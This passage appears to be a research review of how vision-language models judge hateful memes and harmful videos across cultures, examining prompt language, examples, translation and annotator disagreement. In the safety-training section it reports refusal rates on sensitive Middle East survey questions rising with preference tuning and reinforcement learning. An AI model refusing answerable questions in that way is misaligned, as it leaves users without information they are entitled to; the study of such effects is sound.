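The Arabic memes contain a lot of regional political propaganda and religious symbolism. The Spanish memes come from Mexico, and the English ones come from Kiela and colleagues' dataset.

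The researchers tested seven general-purpose models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5-VL 7B, InstructBLIP and two versions of CogVLM2, one tuned for English and one for Chinese. Several of them are small, and all are now well behind the best models. The researchers gave each model the picture and the typed caption, with instructions in either English or the language of the meme. The instructions included either no examples or one example per label.

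The researchers scored the answers by macro-F1. For a single label, the F1 score combines precision P (the share of memes given that label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of deserving memes that get it):

F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R).

A lower macro-F1 score in one language is not evidence that the models understand that culture less well, because the score also depends on the dataset. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, and the result depends heavily on the share of memes that are hateful. A model that wrongly flags 22% of harmless memes and misses 14% of hateful ones would score 0.82 if half the memes were hateful, but only 0.69 if 13% were. The datasets also define hate differently, and the Spanish one has three labels instead of two.

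The German memes in the 2026 study were translated from English. The researchers name their source as GerMemeHate, which Gold, Aggarwal and Zesch (2021) made by translating the captions of 230 of Kiela and colleagues' English memes and leaving the pictures unchanged. Gold and colleagues' German annotators called 38% of their memes hateful, or about 87, but the dataset in the 2026 study has 104 hateful memes. Its labels may be the original English ones, or the memes may come from Multi3Hate, which the researchers cite for this dataset and whose memes were also translated from English.

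GerMemeHate allows a small comparison between countries. Its German annotators labelled 38% of the memes hateful, while the original annotators had labelled 52% of the same memes hateful, although both groups used the same definition. Forty-five memes were hateful only by the original labels. Nine were hateful only by the German labels, and four of those nine were about the Second World War. Some of the 45 relied on stereotypes that the German annotators didn't know, such as the one that Black people can't swim, so part of the difference came from missing knowledge rather than different norms. In Multi3Hate, by contrast, German majorities flagged more memes than American majorities did. GerMemeHate had only two German annotators, so neither result should be read as a measure of how strict Germans are.

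### Native-language prompts rarely helped

In their abstract, the researchers write that native-language prompts and single examples significantly improve detection. Their results support this for examples but not for native-language prompts. The average macro-F1 scores over the six languages were:

| Model | English prompt, no example | Native prompt, no example | English prompt, one example per label | Native prompt, one example per label |
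|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.557 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| CogVLM2 (English) | 0.481 | 0.302 | 0.534 | 0.524 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

(The paper also gives 0.667 for Gemini's first score and 0.574 for Llama 4's, but the scores for the six languages average 0.663 and 0.557.)

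When given no examples, five of the seven models had lower average scores with native-language prompts than with English ones. Excluding the English memes, for which the two prompts are the same, native-language prompts gave higher scores in only 11 of the 35 combinations of model and language.

Gemini's small improvement depends on a single meme. Its German error rates are consistent with a test set of 19 memes, 11 hateful and 8 harmless. With German instructions, Gemini wrongly flagged four of the harmless memes instead of five, which raised its German score from 0.635 to 0.708. If it had still flagged the fifth, its average over the six languages would have fallen slightly.

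The large drop for the two CogVLM2 models has little to do with culture either. With native prompts, the two models' scores are identical to four decimal places in each of Arabic, Bengali, German and Italian. A program that calls every meme hateful has a macro-F1 of h/(1 + h), where h is the share of hateful memes. That gives 0.27 for the Bengali dataset and 0.33 for the Italian one, and the models scored 0.27 and 0.34. They probably gave the same answer for every meme. However, the paper's table of error rates lists the Chinese version as missing 61% of hateful Arabic memes, which conflicts with this explanation, so either that table or the table of scores must be wrong about these models.

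Most of GPT-4o-mini's drop comes from Arabic, where its score fell from 0.655 to 0.316. Without the Arabic memes, its average fell only from 0.614 to 0.600. The researchers suggest that native-language prompts make GPT-4o-mini oversensitive to particular words, such as slang, in harmless memes. This may be true of Arabic, where the share of harmless memes it flagged rose from 22% to 57%. But the share fell from 25% to 6% in Italian and from 17% to 11% in Spanish, so native-language prompts did not consistently make the model stricter.

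These error rates are rough. On English memes, the "English" and "native" prompts are the same, and GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 is the same in both columns, yet the paper lists false positive rates of 45% and 29%. The rates can therefore differ by 16 points even when the prompt doesn't change. The increase in Arabic is more than twice as large, and the F1 score also fell, which confirms that the model performed much worse there.

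These results agree with those of Multi3Hate, in which native-language prompts barely changed how well GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL matched the local labels.

### What one example changes

For each language, two native speakers each picked a typical hateful meme and a typical harmless one, then agreed on a final pair. Every model received the same pair as examples, with a reason for each label. When prompted in the native language, all seven models scored higher with the examples than without them. When prompted in English, four models clearly improved, Gemini and Qwen hardly changed, and the Chinese version of CogVLM2 got worse.

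On Arabic memes, the examples undid the damage from the native-language prompt, but at a cost. If 1,000 memes contained the same share of hate as the Arabic dataset, GPT-4o-mini's error rates would give roughly these numbers of mistakes:

| Prompt | Harmless memes flagged (of 870) | Hateful memes missed (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 191 | 18 |
| Arabic, no example | 496 | 9 |
| English, one example per label | 87 | 42 |
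| Arabic, one example per label | 87 | 47 |

With the examples, GPT-4o-mini wrongly removed far fewer posts than it did with the English prompt without examples, but it missed more than twice as much hate. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake a platform considers worse. When the prompt included the examples, the language of the instructions made almost no difference.

The researchers describe the examples as a cultural intervention, meaning that the model learns local standards from a typical local meme. But examples also helped on English memes, raising GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.646 to 0.726 and Llama 4's from 0.574 to 0.674. GPT-4o-mini gained about as much on these as it did on Arabic memes with English instructions, while its Bengali and Italian scores fell. The improvement could have happened without any cultural learning, because an example also shows a model what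 form the answer should take and how bad a meme has to be before it counts as hateful. Each language had only one fixed pair of examples, so a different pair might have had a different effect.

Training on local data also has limits. The researchers trained two specialised detection methods separately on each dataset. One of them, PromptHate, worked well on languages close to its training language, such as Italian after training on Spanish, but badly on distant ones. The general-purpose models were more dependable across languages, and the researchers recommend combining them with small models trained for each place.

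### Translated captions

Many moderation systems translate a post into English before judging it. To simulate this, the researchers used Google Translate to translate each caption into all the other languages. Every model they tested scored best with the original caption. They present the scores in heatmaps and don't report the average drop.

One Arabic meme shows how translation can turn a harmless joke into apparent hate speech. In the picture, someone reacts with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint, and the caption literally means "You made me hate girls." In colloquial Arabic, people say this kind of thing in arguments, and the meaning is closer to "you've put me off dating." The English translation puts the word "hate" next to a group defined by gender, and the model flagged the meme.

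Translation can also hide hate. The researchers found that Bengali captions often lost their sarcasm in English, and that Arabic dialect and political references turned into neutral phrases.

Native speakers rated 50 translated captions per language pair on a four-point scale to measure how much meaning was lost. Translations into English received average ratings of 2.89 for Spanish, 3.00 for Bengali, 3.11 for Italian and 3.75 for Arabic. German captions received 4.00, which makes sense because they had originally been translated from English. The researchers still report lower scores for translated captions in every language, including German, so lost meaning can't be the only cause.

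The test's design suggests another cause. The researchers translated only the typed caption and left the words in the picture alone, so a model might see Arabic text in the meme and an English version of it in the prompt. This mismatch could confuse a model even if the translation is excellent. Real systems would usually leave the words in the picture untranslated too, so the loss still matters in practice, but it doesn't measure how much cultural meaning the translation removed.

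### Do the models follow Western norms?

Nobody asked Americans or Europeans to judge the Arabic memes, so the data can't support the researchers' conclusion that the models converge on Western safety norms. American annotators might well have taken the quarrelling couple with the words "You made me hate girls" for a joke too, and the model would then have been wrong by American standards as well.

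The scores for each language also don't show whether the models apply American norms. If they did, we might expect them to do best on the English memes, which come from American social media groups. Gemini scored lower on those (0.650) than on the Arabic ones (0.756), but the harmless variants in the English dataset make it unusually hard, so the lower score is weak evidence about norms.

The researchers also blame GPT-4o-mini's trouble with native-language prompts on English-centred safety training. They didn't examine that training, and other models had similar trouble. Qwen 2.5-VL, a Chinese model, wrongly flagged 20% of harmless Bengali memes when instructed in English and 64% when instructed in Bengali. A poor grasp of the instructions would explain this at least as well as a conflict between cultures.

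The study is better evidence that the models failed to catch hate. With English prompts and no example, Gemini missed 70% of the hateful Bengali memes, Llama 4 missed 81% and GPT-4o-mini missed 50%. Gemini wrongly flagged only 6% of the harmless ones. In a comparison like Multi3Hate, this tendency to label memes harmless could be mistaken for agreement with Americans.

### TikTok videos in France, Italy and Sweden

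In August 2026, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* extended this kind of test to video. The researchers set up TikTok accounts in France, Italy and Sweden for users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos. They drew 100 videos per country for validation. Two native speakers in each country judged whether each video was harmful, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a label.

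Four models judged the same videos using a shared English prompt. The prompt drew on TikTok's guidelines to define 13 kinds of harm, including hate speech, nudity, gambling and dangerous challenges. The best results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was given eight still frames, the description and a transcript of the sound.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance:

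κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Country | Gemini and the final labels | The two annotators, before discussion | Harmful videos in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.29 | 0.42 | about 1 in 5 |
| Italy | 0.46 | 0.65 | about 1 in 2 |
| Sweden | 0.36 | 0.48 | about 1 in 3 |

Gemini agreed most with the Italian annotators, but this is poor evidence that it shares Italian standards. The 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.03 to 0.52 for France, 0.29 to 0.63 for Italy), so the order of the countries could be due to chance. The annotators also agreed with each other most in Italy and least in France. Gemini's kappa was 69% to 74% of theirs in all three countries, so the researchers suspect that label quality explains most of the difference.

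They also point out that kappa tends to be lower when one label is rare, as "harmful" was in France. This effect seems small here. Gemini caught about 60% of the harmful Italian videos and cleared about 85% of the harmless ones. At those rates, the French mix of videos would have lowered its kappa only from about 0.45 to 0.42. The actual French kappa is lower because Gemini caught only a third of the roughly 20 harmful French videos. With so few, a different judgement on a handful of them could change the result.

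The countries differ in other ways too. Each pair of annotators judged different videos, and Gemini's safety filter blocked more French videos than Italian or Swedish ones. Among the videos TikTok showed to accounts that only scrolled, only 11 to 21% were in the country's main language, while 30 to 48% were in English. The annotators were applying TikTok's rules, so the labels don't show what French or Swedish people in general find harmful.

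Differences in a model's accuracy between countries can still distort what researchers conclude about those countries. The audit used Gemini's verdicts on more than 5,000 videos to estimate how much harmful content each account saw, and Italy came out highest at every age. Such an estimate can be corrected with the precision P and recall R from the validation videos:

corrected rate = flagged rate × P / R.

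In France, precision was 0.50 and recall 0.33, so the corrected rate is about one and a half times the original. For the 40-year-old users, the correction raised the French figure from 32% to about 49%, above Italy's corrected 38%. This changed which country looked worst, but the correction is uncertain because it comes from fewer than 100 videos per country.

### Judging behaviour by the norms of a named country

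Tests on memes and videos don't show whether a model lacks information about a country's norms or has it but doesn't use it. Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for that information directly in *NORMVIZ*, although they studied social norms instead of hate speech. They named the country in the prompt and asked the model whether the behaviour in an image was culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral there. Naming the country removed the ambiguity that could lead a model to default to American norms.

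The dataset has 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The two images in a pair differ in one important detail. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four fish in the first image and three in the second. The Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", so only the first gift is offensive. Annotators from each country checked the images, with three judging each pair. A model gets credit only if it classifies both images correctly.

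Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 21 models, with 25.3% of pairs correct, and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%. Independent random guesses among three answers would get about 11%. The models did worst on countries in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and better on those in Western Europe and South America. Some of that difference may reflect harder questions, since each country has its own norms and images. AI systems generated or edited the images in about 93% of the pairs, and the three models the researchers examined most closely did worse on real photographs.

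Yerukola and colleagues replaced each image with a written description to test whether the models had misread the images. GPT-5.2's accuracy doubled to 45.3% and Gemini's rose to 40.8%, so part of the problem was visual. The descriptions also made the task easier by mentioning the important detail, such as chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice, which a model given the picture would have to identify. Even with the descriptions, the best model failed on more than half of the pairs, which the researchers attribute to weak reasoning about cultural norms. Disagreement among the annotators may also contribute, because whether a custom is "significant" or merely "neutral" can be a matter of opinion.

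Training can teach some of this. The researchers made 64,000 images with explanations of the norms involved and used them to train a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B. Its accuracy rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, slightly above Gemini's. The gains were largest in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, but accuracy on Argentina fell by 11.5 points. Giving the model descriptions of the pictures, without any training, raised its accuracy to 30.7%. The descriptions should have helped less than this if the model had already known these norms and simply preferred others.

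### Replies instead of verdicts

All of these studies asked models for a verdict, which researchers can compare with a label. Other studies examine whether models cause offence in ordinary conversation by asking people to judge their replies. The two kinds of study measure different things, since a model might give tactless advice about a gift but still correctly recognise, if asked, that the gift is offensive.

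*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) studied such replies with 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Local experts wrote the prompts in English, based them on local problems, and then translated them into local languages. Each prompt combines a short text with a picture, and neither is a problem alone. For example, a user might ask "Should I gift this?" and attach a picture of a clock. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral.

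A reply that recommends the clock is culturally inappropriate but puts nobody in danger, so Parrish and colleagues rated safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Advice to pack an e-cigarette for a trip to Singapore fails on safety, because importing one is illegal there.

Three anonymous models with downloadable weights answered the prompts, and a panel of language models scored their replies from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In all 42 combinations of model, place and language, the replies scored worse on cultural appropriateness than on safety. A test of safety alone would have missed many of the failures.

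The language of the prompt mattered most for the weakest model. Its cultural score for Pakistan was 0.13 with English prompts and 0.88 with Urdu prompts, and its score for India was 0.40 with English prompts and 0.86 with Hindi prompts. The largest model did slightly better in Urdu and Hindi than in English. These scores seem to come from small samples (0.0476, for example, is one in 21), so small differences between places mean little.

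Even the large differences may be due more to language than to culture. Across the three models, between 18% and 29% of replies in the local languages were badly ungrammatical, except in Taiwan, where 0.6% were. In English, at most 1.7% were. A person reading a garbled Hindi reply may find it inappropriate whatever norms it reflects.

Some failures began with models misidentifying what was in the picture. In a separate check of three leading commercial models, all three mistook camphor cubes for sugar when a user in Singapore asked in Tamil whether the cubes were safe to eat. Two of the models said they were, although camphor is poisonous. A better understanding of Singaporean manners would not have prevented this error.

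The researchers call their results preliminary, mainly because of the automated judge. For models with few violations, the judge missed 61 to 68% of the violations that human raters found, so a model with a good score may still have given many bad replies.

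## Why do models agree more with US annotators, and what changes it?

Nobody has established why vision-language models agree more with US annotators about hate speech. The best evidence comes from experiments on other judgements about pictures, and it suggests that the cause is the large share of English in the models' training text. Safety training could also contribute, but the evidence is indirect. Telling a model which country to judge for hasn't helped, but training it on labels from that country has, although labels from another country produced most of the same improvement.

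### Experiments with matched models

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, measured a model's Western bias as a ratio:

bias = score on Western examples ÷ score on East Asian examples.

A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means the model scores twice as high on the Western examples. The researchers used three tasks: naming household objects in photographs, answering multiple-choice questions about pictures, and naming the emotion that a work of art evokes. The first two tasks use different pictures for the Western and East Asian examples, but in the art task, English and Chinese speakers labelled the same works.

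More than 90% of the results from six existing models showed a Western bias. Asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the bias ratio in 15 of 30 comparisons, but some of those reductions mean little. For example, one version of LLaVA-1.5 counts as improved even though, when asked in Chinese, it named only 0.4% of the objects from each region correctly.

Existing models differ in too many ways to show what causes the bias, so Ananthram and colleagues trained their own. They attached the same image encoder to two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 from the American company Meta and Baichuan 2 from the Chinese company Baichuan. Both had learned from about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 2's text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, while Baichuan 2's was a balanced mix of the two. They then trained three versions of each model on about 750,000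 image-text examples in English, in Chinese or in both, which produced six VLMs.

The table gives the ratios for English- and Chinese-speaking countries or annotators. The image-text examples were in the same language as the prompt.

| Task | Llama 2, English prompt | Baichuan 2, English prompt | Llama 2, Chinese prompt | Baichuan 2, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
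| Answering questions | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| Emotions, all works | 2.20 | 1.98 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Emotions, opposite reactions | 3.45 | 2.71 | 2.47 | 1.23 |

With Chinese prompts, the models built on Baichuan 2 were much less biased on questions and emotions, and these differences are statistically significant. With English prompts, the differences were smaller. The fall from 2.20 to 1.98 is significant, but it comes from accuracy against Chinese speakers' labels rising only from 13.3% to 14.7%. The paper's text also reports the fall from 3.45 to 2.71 as significant, although its table gives a p-value of 0.08. The choice of language model made no significant difference to naming objects.

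The last row is the closest to a set of disputed memes. It covers works that one group of annotators found pleasant and the other unpleasant, so no answer can match both. With Chinese prompts, the Llama 2 model matched the English speakers on 20.7% of these works and the Chinese speakers on 8.4%, while Baichuan 2 matched them on 30.6% and 24.9%. Matches with the English speakers therefore made up 71% of all matches for Llama 2 and 55% for Baichuan 2. With English prompts, they made up 78% and 73%.

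Prompt language strongly affected these emotion judgements. In the models trained on image-text examples in both languages, switching the prompt from English to Chinese lowered the ratio for all works from 2.65 to 1.40 with Llama 2 and from 3.39 to 1.18 with Baichuan 2. But bilingual training did not reduce bias in general. With English prompts, the Baichuan 2 model's ratio was 3.39 after bilingual image-text training, compared with 1.98 after English-only training. The model seems to have learned to associate each language more closely with its speakers' reactions.

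The researchers translated the models' internal states at each layer into the nearest words. Llama 2's states corresponded almost entirely to English words, even when it was writing Chinese. Baichuan 2's states corresponded to both English and Chinese words and were closer to the reasons Chinese speakers had given for their labels.

### From paintings to hateful memes

The question task mostly tests knowledge, such as recognising a Chinese breakfast food, and a model can lack that knowledge without being biased towards American norms. The emotion task is more relevant to hate speech because two groups of viewers disagree about the same picture and neither is wrong. Its results show that the text a language model learns from can affect whose reactions a VLM reproduces.

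Even so, judging whether something is hateful differs from reacting to a painting. In the art study, the prompt's language is a useful clue to whose emotion the model should name, as it is to whose values a survey question is about, whereas Multi3Hate gave the models a fixed definition to apply. The art study also grouped people by language rather than country, so its results can't distinguish American reactions from British ones.

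On English memes, InternVL2 agreed less with Chinese annotators than with any other group, and Qwen2-VL's agreement was lowest with Chinese and Indian annotators, at 58 to 59%. Both models come from Chinese developers, so they should have agreed relatively well with Chinese annotators if the amount of Chinese text also decided hate verdicts. The low agreement may be because the models flagged few memes while the Chinese annotators were the strictest, but it shows that a model from a Chinese developer won't necessarily judge memes as Chinese annotators do.

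Ananthram and colleagues expect the bias to be worse for cultures that have less text online than China does. The largest of GPT-4o's four gaps is for India, which fits that prediction, but the model's weaker reading of Hindi or the memes' English-language source could also explain it.

### The case for safety training

Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 also differ in how their developers tuned them. After pre-training a model on a large body of text, developers usually train it on sample answers and then on people's preferences between answers. At this stage they teach it to refuse harmful requests and follow rules about topics such as hate speech. Baichuan published few details of its preference tuning, so Ananthram and colleagues couldn't match the two models on it. Some of the difference they attribute to pre-training text could come from this tuning instead.

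Safety training is a plausible reason that models agree more with US annotators about what is hateful, because developers' rules deal with hate directly. If mostly American raters decide which answers are acceptable, a model could learn an American threshold for hate even if its training text were balanced across cultures.

*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* blames safety training for GPT-4o-mini's trouble with native-language prompts, but it infers this from the model's answers and does not compare versions of the model with different safety training. Its main example, the Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel, doesn't test this explanation, because the error came from an English translation of the caption rather than an Arabic prompt.

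*The Alignment Veto* offers more direct evidence, although it concerns survey questions instead of memes. It compares versions of the same model from successive stages of training. For OLMo-32B, an openly documented American model, the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions about the Middle East and North Africa rose from 9.3% after training on sample answers to 18.6% after preference tuning and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The questions covered topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. When the model did answer, the closeness of its answers to each country's average response rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed level, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

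Later training made OLMo much less willing to answer, but its answers did not move away from local opinion. This is evidence that safety training affects how models handle culturally sensitive topics, but it doesn't explain why they agree more with US annotators. In Multi3Hate, a refusal would probably count as a wrong answer against every country's labels. Refusals would widen the gap for India only if they occurred mainly on memes that the model would otherwise have judged as Indians do.

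The same study found that models answered some questions readily but inaccurately, especially questions about gender equality. The researchers attribute this to what the models had learned about the region, rather than to a safety rule that blocked a better answer. ALLaM-7B, a model specialised in Arabic, had the largest difference in refusals between sensitive and harmless questions, at 37.6 points, so an American origin doesn't explain the refusals.

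*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studies this stage by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. The models had to choose between a local custom and a personal preference. In one case, a guest in India could wait for the host to begin eating or start while the food was hot. Instruction tuning made Llama much more likely to allow the preference and Qwen slightly more likely, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the custom. One Chinese and one Western model moved in each direction, so the direction did not depend on where the developer was based.

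Developers can also use this stage to improve models' cultural behaviour. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) tuned models on pairs of culturally safe and unsafe replies, and scores on four measures of cultural safety rose by 3 to 28 percentage points over a GPT-4o baseline. Ordinary training on good replies worked better. Both studies suggest that the effect depends on the examples and preferences a developer chooses. Neither compares hate verdicts before and after safety training, so how much safety training contributes to the US gap remains unknown.

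### Naming the country in the prompt

The simplest way to ask a model for another country's standard is to name the country. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4, for example, whether a post was hateful "in Australia". Naming Singapore lowered the model's accuracy against Singaporean labels from 74.7% to 73.3%. Its accuracy against American labels fell by about as much, from 80.6% to 79.6%, so the gap stayed at around 6 points.

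Naming a country changed GPT-4's answers on 6.5 to 8% of the posts, or roughly 100 to 130, but the changes did not bring its answers closer to that country's labels.

Bui and colleagues had no more success with memes. They used English instructions, typed captions and memes in each country's language. The changes in accuracy against the matching country's labels, in percentage points, were:

| Memes and labels | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL 72B |
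|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| Spanish, Mexico | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Hindi, India | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Mandarin, China | −1.4 | −2.7 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell against all five countries' labels in all five meme languages. None of these drops is statistically significant, but the extra words seem to have made the model slightly worse at the task in general.

The prompt's wording may be part of the reason. "Hate in Germany" could refer to German law, German public opinion or a meme posted in Germany. The prompt also kept the United Nations definition, which applies the same standard everywhere. Even a model that understood the request might not know the local norms. When Yerukola and colleagues also named the country, the best model they tested classified only a quarter of image pairs correctly. Lee and colleagues suggest that background information about a country might work better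 than its name alone.

Showing a model one example per label changed its verdicts more than naming a country did. But the examples also helped on English memes, so they may have taught the model little about culture.

### Training on one country's labels

Bui and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen2-VL 7B on the labels themselves, separately for each country. They split the 300 memes into three parts, trained the model on two parts and tested it on the third, and rotated the parts until they had tested every meme. Each version therefore learned from only about 200 labelled memes. Its accuracy against each country's labels was:

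| Training labels | US | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| US | 71.5 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Germany | 70.1 | 74.1 | 71.9 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Mexico | 69.2 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| India | 69.5 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| China | 70.1 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

Training on Indian labels raised accuracy against those labels from 62.3% to 69.4%, the largest gain for any country. Training on Chinese labels raised accuracy against the Indian labels almost as much, to 68.8%, a difference of about two memes. Averaged over the five countries, accuracy rose by 5.8 points with the country's own labels and by 4.0 points with another country's, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on using the country's own labels.

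Some of that general gain may be unrelated to hate speech. The untrained model's figures are averages over six prompts, but the researchers trained it on only one, so it may partly have learned how to answer that prompt. The 300 memes also share 45 templates, so if the researchers split the memes at random, the same pictures will have appeared in both training and testing.

The remaining 1.8 points may reflect something specific to each country. In every column, the country's own labels produced the highest accuracy, which would be unlikely if the source of the labels made no difference. But the lead over the second-best version was small, from 0.1 points for China to 1.4 for the United States.

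Before training, the model's accuracy was 5.1 points higher against American labels than against Indian ones. This gap was 5.6 points after training on American labels and 0.1 after training on Indian labels. Training on other countries' labels also reduced it, to 1.1 points with Mexican labels, 1.3 with Chinese and 2.6 with German. A platform could therefore close most of the gap without Indian labels by training on Mexican or Chinese ones.

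Strictness is one possible reason. Annotators in each of the other four countries flagged more memes than the Americans did, so a model trained on their labels would learn to flag more. But strictness doesn't explain everything, since Mexican labels narrowed the gap more than German labels did, even though the Mexican annotators flagged fewer memes.

### Predicting individual annotators

Training on a country's majority labels treats everyone there as having the same opinion. In *Seeing Hate Differently*, Cai and Zafarani (2025) instead tried to predict individual annotators' votes on the text posts in CREHate. They point out that pairs of Singaporean annotators agreed less often than pairs made up of a Singaporean and an American.

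Their method represents each annotator by combinations of background attributes, such as "American and Christian" or "American, Christian and male". For every combination, it pools the votes of all annotators who share it and summarises their pattern of judgements as a short list of numbers, called a vector. An annotator's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors for her combinations. A classifier then uses her vector and the post to predict whether she would call the post hateful.

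The method predicted 77.4% of the votes correctly, compared with 76.4% for the best trained language model it was tested against and 71.1% for GPT-5 without training. When Cai and Zafarani removed the information about the annotator, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 76.2%, so most of the method's success came from the posts.

In a separate test of a general-purpose language model, an annotator's past votes were more useful than demographic details. The model's accuracy was 57.2% with neither, 56.8% with demographic details and 61.5% with examples of past votes. Giving it both was slightly worse than giving it the votes alone.

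Cai and Zafarani doubt that their model has captured culture. They expected a model that had done so to predict higher hate scores from women for insults against women, and from men for insults against men. Their model predicted higher scores from women in both cases, though they acknowledge that women may object more to such insults in general.

### Judges with regional knowledge

A model might do better with information about a region than with just a country's name. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) used the same language model as seven judges, which rated written descriptions of scenes for harm from 0 to 10. Six judges played fictional anthropologists from different regions, and each received a description of its region's history, religion and social norms. The seventh received no cultural instructions.

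On 10,709 scenes with a harmful meaning specific to one region, the judge for that region gave an average score of 7.74, compared with 6.92 from the judge without cultural instructions. The scores differed by only 0.02 on 2,648 scenes whose harm can be recognised without local knowledge, so the regional judges were not just harsher in general.

Jang and colleagues also gave the East Asian judge the European description. It rated East Asian scenes at 7.16 with that description, compared with 7.67 with the East Asian one and 7.45 with none. The effect therefore depended on the description's content, which may help explain why a country name alone did so little in the earlier studies.

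The size of the effect depends on the model. When eight other models judged the East Asian scenes, cultural instructions raised their scores by between 0.06 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.82 points (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Most of these models also judged the general scenes somewhat more harshly. GPT-5.4's scores rose by 0.40 on the culture-specific scenes and 0.20 on the general ones, so perhaps half of its increase on the culture-specific scenes was unrelated to local knowledge.

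These scores measure only whether a judge underrates harm. Native speakers had confirmed that every culture-specific scene was harmful in its region, so a higher score always looked like an improvement, and a judge that also rated harmless local customs as harmful would have done just as well. The judges also read text, not images, and an AI persona is a poor substitute for people from the region. The results suggest that regional information can help a model recognise harm it would otherwise underrate, but they don't suggest that the model would match local people's judgements of memes.

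### Whose standard should a model follow?

All of these attempts need a target, and the cross-cultural hate-speech studies usually use the majority opinion in each country. The argument for this is that people who use a platform should have a say in its rules. If most Indians find a joke acceptable, it is hard to justify removing it in India on the grounds that Americans would object. Bui and colleagues warn that a model which consistently follows American judgements could marginalise other cultures.

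The most serious objection is that a majority may tolerate hatred of a minority. A model that matched the majority's judgements perfectly would then leave up the posts that do the most harm to people with the least power to object. This matters in practice for Multi3Hate, where many memes are about religious, ethnic or sexual minorities. When annotators with ties to both India and the United States explained the disagreements, one theme they mentioned was sensitivity around minority groups. American and Chinese labels matched on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, although there are few such memes.

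The composition of the panels makes the problem worse. About 21% of the Indian annotators were Muslim. If panels of five were drawn at random from a group with that share, only about 7% of them would have a Muslim majority, so the label for a meme about Islam would nearly always depend on what non-Muslims thought of it. No annotator in any country gave Judaism as their religion, although it is one of the dataset's 15 topics.

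A platform could instead give more weight to the people a post targets. They bear the harm, and they are more likely to recognise a coded insult. But members of a minority disagree with one another too, and someone has to decide who speaks for them. Some may also want the platform to remove criticism of their religion or its leaders, which the United Nations does not count as hate speech. Small groups are harder to recruit from, so their labels would be noisier unless researchers sought out enough annotators.

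Even the majority view can be hard to identify. In a study in five countries, Borah and colleagues found that people agreed least about how to weigh customs against personal preferences when the situation was set in their own country. Outsiders may have a simpler idea of a country's norms than the people who live there.

With a single rule for the whole platform, nobody has to choose between local publics. Users know what to expect, a post doesn't become acceptable when it crosses a border, and a minority gets the same protection everywhere. But someone still has to interpret the rule, and words such as "demeaning" leave room for the norms of whoever wrote it or trained the model. Applying it also takes local knowledge, because a moderator can't enforce a ban on racist symbols without recognising them.

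Local law has the advantages that platforms have to obey it, courts can review how officials apply it, and it can protect minorities from majority opinion. Jang and colleagues' sources include India's 1989 act against atrocities towards disadvantaged castes and tribes, under which courts have ruled on caste insults, and Germany's ban on the symbols of outlawed organisations. But a law may protect speech that most people find hateful, as American law does, and a government can use a vague law to silence minorities or critics it dislikes.

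A platform can combine these standards, for instance by removing posts in the countries where they are illegal and applying a common rule to the rest, with advice from local people and targeted groups on what a post means. It then needs different labels to test its model, because majority verdicts would show how often the model's judgements differ from public opinion, and some of those judgements would be correct under the platform's rule.

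## Which experiments can separate cultural bias from language effects?

No published study of hateful memes appears to vary the annotators' country and their language separately, so it remains uncertain how much of the US gap comes from culture and how much from language. An experiment that could separate them would need about three times as many memes as Multi3Hate, and annotators from several countries that share a language. The existing studies compare as follows:

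| Study | Annotators' country | Annotators' language | Language of the content | Prompt language | Origin of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bui and colleagues (Multi3Hate) | Five countries | Changes with country | Same memes in five languages | English, or the meme's language | One English-language site |
| Lee and colleagues (CREHate) | Five countries | English | English | English | A mostly North American collection, plus posts from four other countries |
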